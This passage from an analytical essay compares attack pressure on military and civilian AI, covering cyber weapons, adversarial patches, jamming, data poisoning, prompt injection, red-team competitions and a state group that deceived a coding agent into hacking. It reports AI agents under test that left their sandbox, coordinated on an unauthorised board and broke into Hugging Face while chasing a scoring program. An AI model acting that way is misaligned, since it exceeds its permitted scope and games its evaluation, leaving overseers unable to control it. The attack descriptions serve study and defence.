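| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers | At least 100; more than 150 by another count | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more; 19,000 NHS appointments cancelled | An accidental or unexplained kill switch |
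| NotPetya, 2017 | No reliable total; Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs | 65 in Microsoft's early count | More than $10 billion, by a White House estimate | Spread within connected networks only; no limit on which computers it damaged |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | Ukraine and several others in Europe | Almost 30,000 replacement modems; no public total | Separation between parts of Viasat's network |

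### Conditions on the payload

Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread far beyond their makers' main targets. The difference in harm came from the second factor in the equation, the share of infected computers on which the payload acted, which was close to one for NotPetya and close to zero for Stuxnet outside Natanz.

The people behind NotPetya could probably have limited the damage to companies they had selected. The security company ESET found that the backdoor they had placed in M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of each company using the program, so they could have checked that number before destroying anything. This check would not have been perfect, since a Ukrainian subsidiary can share computers with its foreign owner, but it would have spared many victims.

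Making a cyber weapon this precise takes a lot of work, however. Falliere and colleagues guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting the work of finding out how the plant's equipment was arranged. An army that needs a weapon by the day of an invasion may not have that long. Stuxnet's makers also had a selfish reason for restraint, because a worm that broke machinery in other countries would have attracted investigators and ended the operation, but an attacker who wants sudden, visible disruption doesn't have that reason.

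A weapon's spread can do harm even when its payload is harmless. Owners still had to find and remove Stuxnet from their computers, and anyone who had a copy could study it. Private researchers worked out most of its methods within months. A software interlock can also contain errors. The available evidence suggests that Stuxnet's interlock worked, but this is only one case, and nobody knows how many similar weapons never left their targets and so never became famous.

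These cases give some support to the argument that military systems are the worst place to lose control of AI. State cyber weapons caused enormous damage to companies and hospitals that had no part in any conflict, and the weapons could not run out of ammunition. But the damage was mostly financial and often reversible, unlike the deaths that Patriot errors caused in 2003.

### AI agents outside their test bounds

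The programs described so far followed fixed rules. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on computers, can choose its next step based on what it finds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reports that OpenAI and two outside research groups published afterwards.

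The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 took part in the attack, which lasted several days. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This was a control failure even if the agents were not trying to cause harm, because they pursued a good score by means their operators did not intend.

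The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which is not long for so much material. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the company noze's summary of the report, says that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so a log of what an agent did could be false.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

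Agents of this kind could weaken the safeguards that worked in the earlier cases. Fixing a flaw blocks a simple worm that relies on it, but an agent may look for another. Stuxnet's programmers could write a precise condition, such as the number of frequency converters, and check that the code obeyed it. An instruction to stay within a test is much less precise, and the agent has to interpret it. The 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack also shared messages and ran on similar models, so the attack was closer to the common-mode failure of a drone fleet than to a series of separate accidents.

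AI agents are easier to stop than worms in one respect. A worm runs on its victims' machines, while the most capable AI models need large amounts of specialised computing power. If agents run on their developer's servers, the developer can shut them all down at once. This works something like a fuel limit, though a weaker one if agents can use stolen computing power or if smaller models become good enough at hacking. The developer must also know that its agents are responsible for an attack. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI says it only found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers.

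All of this happened at civilian companies and had civilian victims, which is evidence against the idea that escape is a danger specific to the military. The earlier cases do not support that idea either, because although states aimed or released the code, it spread through ordinary business networks. Armed forces might add to the danger by giving agents permission to break into computers. When a commercial agent breaks into an outside company, it has plainly gone beyond its task, and an investigator can recognise the breach as a failure. A military agent ordered to break into enemy systems would behave in much the same way whether it had the right target or the wrong one, so its supervisors would need to know exactly whose computers it had entered to recognise a mistake.

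## How an opponent makes a system err

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face went wrong without an opponent causing it. An army at war must also expect induced errors, which an opponent causes on purpose. Ordinary test scores don't reliably predict how often these will occur, because testers usually measure errors on typical inputs, while an opponent looks for unusual inputs that cause errors.

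### Average and worst-case error

Suppose a classifier decides whether an image shows a tank. Let x be the image, y the correct answer and f(x) the classifier's answer. Let C be the set of changes that an opponent could make without altering the correct answer, such as painting the tank, and let it include making no change. Then, for an x drawn at random from ordinary images,

average error = P[f(x) ≠ y]

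worst-case error = P[f(c(x)) ≠ y for at least one change c in C]

A classifier's worst-case error rate is at least as high as its average error rate and can be much higher. If an opponent can choose from 230 changes to an image, and each independently has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^230, or about 90%. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of ordinary images may therefore be wrong on 90% of the images an opponent alters. An ordinary test tries only one version of each scene, so it gives almost no information about the other 229.

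This arithmetic holds only if the opponent knows which change will work. An opponent who picks a change at random still succeeds only 1% of the time, so knowing the system helps a great deal.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) tested a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. It was right 95.2% of the time on ordinary photographs, but 3.5% of the time when they altered each photograph by amounts that people hardly notice. A second network, which they trained on altered photographs, was right 45.8% of the time on altered photographs and 87.3% of the time on ordinary ones. A buyer who compared only the scores on ordinary photographs would have chosen the first network, which was far easier to fool.

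Accuracy can also fall without an opponent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says the image recognition in the Pentagon's Maven system was trained mostly on Middle Eastern scenes and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added local satellite images. People tend to notice that kind of failure quickly because it affects most images. An opponent can cause errors on only a few chosen images. If the classifier above is wrong on 1% of ordinary images and 90% of altered ones, and the opponent alters 2% of all images, the overall error rate rises only to 2.8%, even though the altered images may be the ones showing the tanks in an attack.

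### Decoys and altered surfaces

An old way to deceive a sensor is to change what is in front of it. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that the steel company Metinvest had given Ukraine's forces 250 replica guns and radars by August 2023. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People presumably chose those targets, so the weakness is not unique to AI. A missile that hits a wooden launcher in an empty field also does less harm than one that hits a real launcher with its crew.

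Some newer decoys seem meant to fool machines. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes uniformed dummies and imitation machine guns beside roads that Ukrainian drones patrol. They are probably there to distract drones with machine vision, but UNN says no reliable data show whether they do. Russian forces have also painted vehicles with bold stripes. Two specialists told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty in June that unfamiliar patterns might impair image recognition, though developers could retrain the software to recognise them. A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology programme, said a person approves every attack. If so, a dummy has to fool that person as well as the software.

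Simple tricks can fool an AI system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a robot that its engineers had trained for days to detect approaching people. Eight US Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The engineers had trained the robot on Marines who were walking. None of the eight needed access to its software, and a human sentry would probably have noticed a moving box.

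Researchers can also calculate a pattern that misleads a particular detector. They measure how confident the detector is that an image contains a car, then adjust the pattern step by step to lower that confidence. The result is an adversarial patch, which an attacker might print and put on a vehicle's roof. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patches pasted into digital images with printed ones filmed from 40 to 60 metres above three cars. For the digital test, the table gives the detector's score, which was 56% without a patch. For the physical test, it gives the detector's confidence as a share of its normal level.

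| Position of patch | Digital score, random pattern | Digital score, calculated pattern | Confidence with printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20% | 4–6% | 0.20–0.75 of normal |
| Around the car | 27% | 5–7% | 0.43–0.75 of normal |
| On both sides of the car | 40% | 6–11% | Not reported |

Much of the effect came from covering part of the car. A random pattern on the roof cut the score from 56% to 20%, about 70% of the total drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the calculated pattern. Their digital confidence figures support this, since one version of the roof patch lowered confidence by 73% and a random pattern lowered it by 29%. But in the physical test they compared printed patches only with bare cars, so that test doesn't show how much the pattern itself contributed. They also had full access to the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

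Printing and distance greatly limit what an attacker can do. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed patches using only colours their printer could reproduce and sizes that would fit on a vehicle's roof. At the height they modelled, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre patch was only about 36 pixels wide and lost its fine detail. They also compared each patch with another of the same size, and found that simply attaching an object explained most of the apparent success against detectors. Their simulation predicted a success rate of 12.1%. The printed patches had no detectable effect, but the physical test could rule out only rates above 13.3%, so it does not contradict the simulation.

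Other physical tests have had mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues concluded in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) that such attacks were much harder than earlier work had suggested, while Du and colleagues found that patches on and near real cars did work against an overhead detector. There are also cheap defences. A pattern designed for an ordinary camera will usually not hide a vehicle's heat or radar reflection, so an army can check the camera against thermal and radar sensors. It can also train the software on images altered to fool it, as Madry and colleagues did, though this makes the software somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

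### Jamming and spoofing

Electronic warfare has done far more damage in Ukraine than any known adversarial pattern. Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so weak at ground level that a nearby transmitter can jam them by drowning them out, leaving a receiver without a position. Spoofing imitates the signals and gives the receiver a false position that looks valid. Either side can also jam the radio link that carries a drone's video to its pilot and the pilot's commands back to the drone.

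Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the rate had fallen to 6% six weeks later because Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare. The shell had not changed, and an acceptance test before delivery could have measured the initial 70% accurately without predicting the drop.

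Watling and Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was also losing about 10,000 drones a month. They considered Russian electronic warfare a major cause, though the total includes drones lost in other ways.

These losses are strong evidence that opponents can make military systems fail, but weaker evidence that the failures endanger bystanders. A jammed drone often crashes in a field, and a shell without guidance usually misses. A long-range weapon that keeps flying is more dangerous. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russian ports on the Baltic came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within about 48 hours, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody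 was hurt, and the plant kept running.

More drones strayed in the following months. One hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia in May (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). On 19 May a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, the first such case there (Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*). NATO jets shot down another over Latvia on 14 August, and the Latvian military blamed Russian electronic warfare for its entry (Rushton, *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*).

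It is uncertain whether Russia meant the drones to go there. Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved that Russia diverted them deliberately. Military Times suggested in March that the incursions might be a by-product of Russia's defence of its own ports, and Western officials described them as accidents. An accident is plausible because some of the flights covered up to 1,000 kilometres. A drone that loses its satellite signals and holds a course three degrees off will be about 50 kilometres to one side after 1,000 kilometres, but only ten after 200. Jamming alone could therefore explain some of the strays if it began early in the flight. Sending drone after drone to a chosen country would take well-controlled spoofing. In both cases Russia caused the error, because it wanted the drones to miss their targets.

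Engineers protect satellite guidance with antennas that ignore signals from the direction of a jammer and with military satellite signals that carry codes that are hard to imitate. Russia's V2U attack drone instead matches its camera's view to stored pictures of the terrain, and Ukrainian intelligence believes this is because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite guidance unreliable, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

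Jamming also encourages armies to let drones choose their own targets, because a drone that needs no pilot can keep operating when its radio link fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but points out that nobody can correct a mistake once the link is lost. An opponent who jams a drone may therefore cut off the one person who would have recognised a decoy. Both armies also use an alternative to autonomy, which is to control drones through a long fibre-optic cable. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

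### Poisoned training data

An opponent may also interfere with a system long before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns a false association, such as treating a certain kind of civilian lorry as military. A subtler version creates a backdoor, an error that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will almost certainly miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

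In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make even the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish whenever it read a trigger phrase. The larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, although they were trained on far more text, so an attacker may not need to control any fixed share of the data. But gibberish is easy to implant and easy to notice. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past whoever selects the data.

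An opponent can interfere more directly through battlefield data, because an army that trains its software on images of enemy vehicles is learning from scenes the enemy has arranged. Most AI systems stop learning before deployment, but some designs keep learning from new data. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that an opponent could use camouflage and deception to distort what such a weapon learns, so a certificate issued before deployment might no longer describe its behaviour. The article gives no example of a weapon that already does this, and there is no publicly confirmed case of an army poisoning another's targeting software.

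The main defences against poisoning are to record where each piece of data came from, restrict who can change it, and test every updated model on examples the opponent could not have altered. These checks delay updates, which can make a system easier to fool with camouflage. While an army spends a week testing an update, the software it is using may be unable to recognise a new paint pattern.

Discovering an attack can also do harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that officials who learn one AI system has been compromised may start to doubt others. An opponent could benefit from that doubt even if the compromised system had never made a serious mistake.

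### Hidden instructions in text

Unlike image classifiers, language models receive the user's request and the documents they process as one stream of text, and they cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to work on. An attacker who expects a model to read a web page or an email can put instructions in it, and that text may be invisible to human readers. This method is called indirect prompt injection.

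Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test called *AgentDojo*, in which AI agents handle tasks such as email and banking while some of the data they read contain hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and a separate program that looked for such instructions cut the rate to about 8%. However, nobody had designed those attacks to defeat that program. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences against hostile instructions and similar manipulation. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Defences therefore have a gap between average and worst-case error, as do the models they protect.

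In these experiments, the attackers could try repeatedly and see the results. A foreign intelligence service that plants a document on a public website may not know which model will read it or whether the instruction in it worked, but it can plant thousands of documents cheaply. Armed forces already expose models to public material of this kind. The chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo had combined public information with classified intercepts. Nobody has suggested that an opponent planted anything in that case, but an opponent could have exploited the same arrangement.

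Filters are unreliable, so limiting what a model can do after it has read untrusted text is a more dependable defence. A model that summarises foreign websites does not need permission to send messages or edit a target list. Withholding those permissions limits the damage an opponent can do but does not prevent a misleading summary, so analysts still have to check important claims against the original documents.

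### Captured equipment

An opponent may learn how a weapon works from any that crashes without exploding. A simple rocket reveals mostly its parts, but a weapon that recognises its own targets can also reveal what it looks for and which images it uses to navigate.

The onboard computers of Russian Molniya drones, the type that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, had no encryption. Ukrainian investigators could therefore examine the stored terrain images and the code listing the objects each drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks, Tom's Hardware reports. People in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around such tanks to confuse the image recognition. The city's defences also include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting.

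No published figures show how well the sheeting works, and residents would find it hard to judge, because a drone that flies past a covered tank may have failed to recognise it or may have been looking for something else. Netting is easier to assess because it blocks any drone that flies into it, whatever the software has recognised. The sheeting also shows that an induced error can protect civilians, although a drone that overlooks one tank might find another target nearby.

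Experiments by Madry and colleagues suggest how much a captured copy could help an attacker. A network trained on altered photographs classified 45.8% of the photographs correctly when the attackers worked directly from it, and 64.2% when they had only a similar network that had been trained separately. Someone with the exact software can test many changes in private and use only one that works. Laboratory attacks with full access are therefore more relevant to war than they first appear, because armies often lose equipment to each other.

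Designers can encrypt the software or make it erase itself after a crash. Encryption delays investigators but may not stop them, since the drone must decrypt its own program in flight. An army can also change the software faster than the other side can study it, or give different drones different models, so a captured copy is useful against only some of them.

### Testing military AI under attack

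DARPA set up a programme called SABER to find out how much of this matters in combat. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* states that researchers have usually tested poisoning and adversarial patches under well-controlled conditions, that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the real risks "remain largely unknown". This supports neither confidence in military AI nor alarm about it. The striped vehicles and plastic sheeting in Ukraine show that people now attempt such deception in war, but without measurements they don't show how well it works.

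SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the opponent and attacks a system to expose its faults. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan of about two years. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months attacking uncrewed ground vehicles in four exercises, then repeats the process with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told the magazine that researchers had concentrated too much on the AI model. An attacker can also target the system's surroundings, its sensors, its data links or the way developers train and install the model. The case of the Excalibur shell supports him, because Russian forces needed only to interfere with the signals it received.

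In February 2026 the defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). SABER does not appear to have published any results yet, and other exercises are a poor substitute. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) cautions that successful trials may overstate how ready a system is for battle if nobody in them acts as a determined opponent. During Talisman Sabre 2025, for instance, allied forces used AI to combine sensor data in live-fire drills. Such drills can show that the software works and that soldiers can operate it. To estimate the worst-case error, the organisers would also have to give a capable red team the software in advance, since an enemy could get it from a captured drone, and let the team choose when to attack. DARPA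 may keep any SABER results of this kind secret, because a list of attacks that work would also be useful to an enemy.

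## Whether civilian systems face less hostile pressure

Civilian systems have opponents too. Fraudsters attack banks, spammers attack email filters, and anyone with an account can try to trick a chatbot. The argument that hostile opponents make military systems more dangerous therefore holds only if enemies attack military AI harder than criminals and spies already attack civilian AI. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, warns that adversaries can make well-tested military AI fail, but adversaries can do the same to civilian AI.

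The table compares military and civilian systems on six measures. The first five mainly affect the chance of a failure (p in the formula for expected harm), and the sixth is the harm that follows. Military systems have separate columns for peace and war because the pressure on them changes so much when fighting starts.

| Measure | Civilian systems | Military systems in peacetime | Military systems at war |
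|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' resources | Mostly criminals, some states | States, mainly spying | A state's armed forces and intelligence services |
| Number of attempts | Millions a day across all users | Probably few on weapons and targeting software | Constant near the front |
| Access to the system | Often open to anyone | Restricted, with some leaks through suppliers | Captured equipment |
| Feedback to the attacker | Usually immediate | Little | Visible results, often without a visible cause |
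| Speed of repair | Hours to months, and some owners never repair | Often slow | Days to months, and sometimes no repair |
| Harm per success | Usually money, occasionally deaths | Mostly stolen information | Usually a wasted weapon, occasionally many deaths |

### Criminals and states

Most attacks on civilian systems come from people who want money. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with a known motive to extortion or ransomware, and only 4% to espionage alone. Unlike states, few criminals can pay for years of research into one target.

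But states attack companies too. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. War also brings more attacks on civilians' computers. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Cyberattaques en 2026* (2026) reports Microsoft's figures for the year to June 2026. Israel received 7.6% of the malicious activity aimed at the company's customers and Ukraine 4.8%, more than any other country except the United States. Germany, with about eight times as many people as Israel, received 1.7%. These shares depend partly on how many customers Microsoft has in each country, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

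### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing code to exploit flaws and sorting stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

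The operators first had to deceive Claude, so they claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. A state had therefore induced an error in one civilian AI system and used it to attack others. The attack was not fully reliable, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

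The evidence comes from Anthropic alone. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report gave no technical traces that others could look for, which is a good reason for caution about the details. He also complained that the attackers' techniques were all off the shelf. That makes the campaign less novel but no less worrying, because other attackers can get the same tools.

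Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker it covers, including lone individuals, now works in a similar way. If that is right, states are losing part of their advantage in hacking. They keep that advantage in electronic warfare, where an attacker needs powerful transmitters near the target.

### Counting the attempts

Civilian systems face a very large number of attacks. Every day Microsoft screens five billion emails and blocks about 4.5 million new attempts to install malicious software. In another document, Microsoft puts attempts to create fake accounts at 1.6 million an hour. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) estimates that British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the customer's approval.

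Nobody publishes comparable totals for military AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* reports that government was the most attacked sector in Microsoft's latest figures, with 27% of attacks, but this does not show how many were aimed at armed forces or their AI.

The civilian totals also overstate the pressure on any one system, because they cover a vast number of users and most of the five billion emails are presumably harmless. A drone near the front in Ukraine may be jammed on every flight, while a typical email account rarely faces a targeted attack.

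Two public competitions provide a more useful measure, the share of attacks on AI agents that succeed. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. In one job, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes, and competitors saw the results of their attacks immediately. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, which is about 3.4%. The paper's headline rate is 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests 5.7%. Attackers eventually got every model to carry out every type of forbidden behaviour.

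The second competition tested only hidden instructions, and an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid it from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate is close to the 2025 rate, but the tasks and models differed, so the two figures do not show whether agents became harder to fool.

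Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who keeps trying may well succeed. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 139 attempts and a 99% chance after about 920. But the chances varied widely between tasks. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, so repeated attempts would succeed quickly in some jobs and perhaps never in others.

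Both competitions measured what practised attackers can do under favourable conditions. In the second, the attackers could read the agent's conversation before writing the attack and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates they measured as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. A foreign army would usually know much less about the system it wanted to fool.

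### Access and feedback

Anyone can open an account with a commercial AI service and try attacks on it. Weapons and targeting software usually run on closed networks, and few outsiders see them working. This restricted access is the clearest advantage military systems have in peacetime.

An opponent can still practise on a similar system. In the second competition, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the tested attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. If an army uses a version of a commercial model, opponents can practise on the public version, although the army's may respond differently.

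Attackers can also reach military systems through their suppliers. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group, probably linked to Russian intelligence, that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. A captured drone can reveal the same things, but this group needed only access to a company's office network. The theft counts as an attack on a civilian firm, though its main effect may be on a weapon.

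Attackers also need to know whether an attack has worked. A fraudster sees at once whether a payment goes through. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a smaller contest in which competitors could take someone else's $200 prize by finding a shorter attack that still worked, so they had a reason to keep refining their attacks. The Russian-linked group automated this process with AI agents that checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, then rewrote the software until the products no longer detected it.

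Attackers get poorer feedback in war than they do against civilian systems. An army can see an enemy drone crash, but it may not know whether jamming, a decoy or a broken engine was responsible. It learns even less about the enemy's decision-support systems, because it rarely sees their output.

### Attacks saved for war

An attacker who uses a trick shows it to the other side, who may then find a defence. Criminals accept this because an unused trick earns them nothing. A state can wait until a war, when one surprise may be worth more than years of small successes.

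Radar is a well-documented example. By 1942 British scientists knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes. British commanders held the method back, largely because they feared Germany would copy it, and Germany held back its own version for the same reason. British bombers first dropped the strips over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. They lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. German engineers then introduced a radar whose wavelength the strips did not affect, and by early 1944 German night fighters were again inflicting heavy losses.

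A record of peacetime attacks would have given German radar crews little warning of that night. The same could be true of military AI, but this is an inference from older technology. There is no public evidence of how many such methods states are holding back, or whether those methods would work.

States also hold some attacks on civilian systems in reserve. According to Adnkronos' *L’AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina*, Microsoft's latest report finds that states increasingly seek hidden, lasting access to valuable systems, which they could later use for spying or destruction. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis or war. China denies this. The attack on Viasat's modems, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of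 Ukraine, fits this pattern.

Owners of civilian systems therefore get more practice at defending them. Criminals attack banks and email services every day, so the owners of these systems learn something even if a state is holding back its best methods. The owners of targeting software may not face a serious attack until the first day of a war.

### Repair in peace and war

A company that runs software on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once. Many other organisations are slow to make repairs, as the WannaCry outbreak showed. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), attackers now typically turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack in well under 24 hours. Microsoft expects known but unrepaired flaws to accumulate for several years. The company sells security products and benefits from such warnings, but the 72,000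 newly catalogued flaws expected in 2026 would be a record.

Weaknesses in AI models can take longer to correct because developers may have to train a new model. Dziemian and colleagues ran a collection of successful attacks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 45% of the time on the older model and 16% on the newer one. However, competitors had designed none of the attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, and new attacks might succeed more often.

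Armies in peacetime are often slow to fix their systems because they test and certify each change. War can make this much faster. Dave Tremper, then the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, said in April 2022 that SpaceX had used a software change to defeat Russian jamming of its Starlink satellite service within a day of the jamming being reported. Sullivan describes Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme, which gives foreign arms companies real-time data on how their products perform in combat. The programme's head said that companies get expert feedback almost instantly and do not have to wait months for permits. Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer when these products fail.

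Other weapons show the limits of fast repair. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that the United States had stopped supplying the Excalibur artillery shell because Russian jamming made it fail so often, but that the manufacturer of the JDAM guided bomb had provided a patch that kept it useful. Wartime repair can be as fast as civilian repair when software can solve the problem and the manufacturer can deliver it. But a fix that takes two months may arrive after the enemy has changed its methods again.

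### Constant attack or secrecy

Regular attacks can make a system sturdier by exposing flaws that its owner then repairs. Consider a simple model with invented numbers, in which a bank's software and an army's software each start with 100 flaws. Attackers have a 5% chance per month of finding any given flaw in a system they attack, and the owner repairs each flaw as soon as attackers use it. After five years of attacks, the bank's software has about five flaws left (100 × 0.95^60), while the army's software, which nobody has attacked, still has 100.

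If war then begins and the enemy attacks the army's software equally hard, the enemy will find about five flaws in the first month, while the bank's attackers will find roughly one every four months. After a year of fighting and repair, the army's software will still have 54 flaws.

Secrecy can narrow the gap. If it cuts the enemy's chance of finding each flaw from 5% to 1% a month, the enemy finds one flaw in the first month instead of five. That protection lasts only until the enemy captures the software or steals it from a supplier. The model also overstates the bank's security, because updates add new flaws. In addition, some attackers save the flaws they find for later, so the owner doesn't know to repair them.

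British fraud figures partly support the model. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% in 2025, but losses from scams in which victims approved the payment rose by 19%, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). Banks seem to have made their systems harder to defeat, and criminals responded by deceiving customers. If an army hardened its targeting software, the enemy could similarly turn to deceiving the officers who use it.

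Armies can combine the two approaches by having their own staff attack a system and keeping the results secret. The Pentagon's AI office reported in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and analysts had tested language models for military medicine and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. DARPA's SABER programme plans similar work, but its few exercises provide far less practice than 1.8 million attempts in a month, even if each exercise is far more realistic. On this evidence, constant attacks followed by quick repairs probably make a system sturdier than secrecy does, and secrecy works best as an addition to them.

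### What one successful attack costs

The typical successful attack on a civilian does limited damage. UK Finance counted 4.06 million fraud cases in 2025 and losses of £1.28 billion, an average of about £315 each. Victims often get their money back. In the first year of new British rules, customers who had been tricked into paying fraudsters recovered 88% of the losses the rules covered.

A few attacks on civilians are much worse. Microsoft reports that attacks on hospitals and local governments have delayed emergency care. In June 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. A ransomware attack on the laboratory service had caused the delay.

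A successful attack on a weapon also usually does little harm to bystanders, as with most of the drones and shells jammed in Ukraine. The worst cases involve defences, because blinding an air-defence system exposes the people it protects to attack. The Hamburg raids of July and August 1943 killed more than 30,000 people, although the foil strips were only one reason for the bombers' success. Few attacks on a bank or chatbot could do harm on that scale, but an attack on a power grid or water supply might.

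### Where the premise holds

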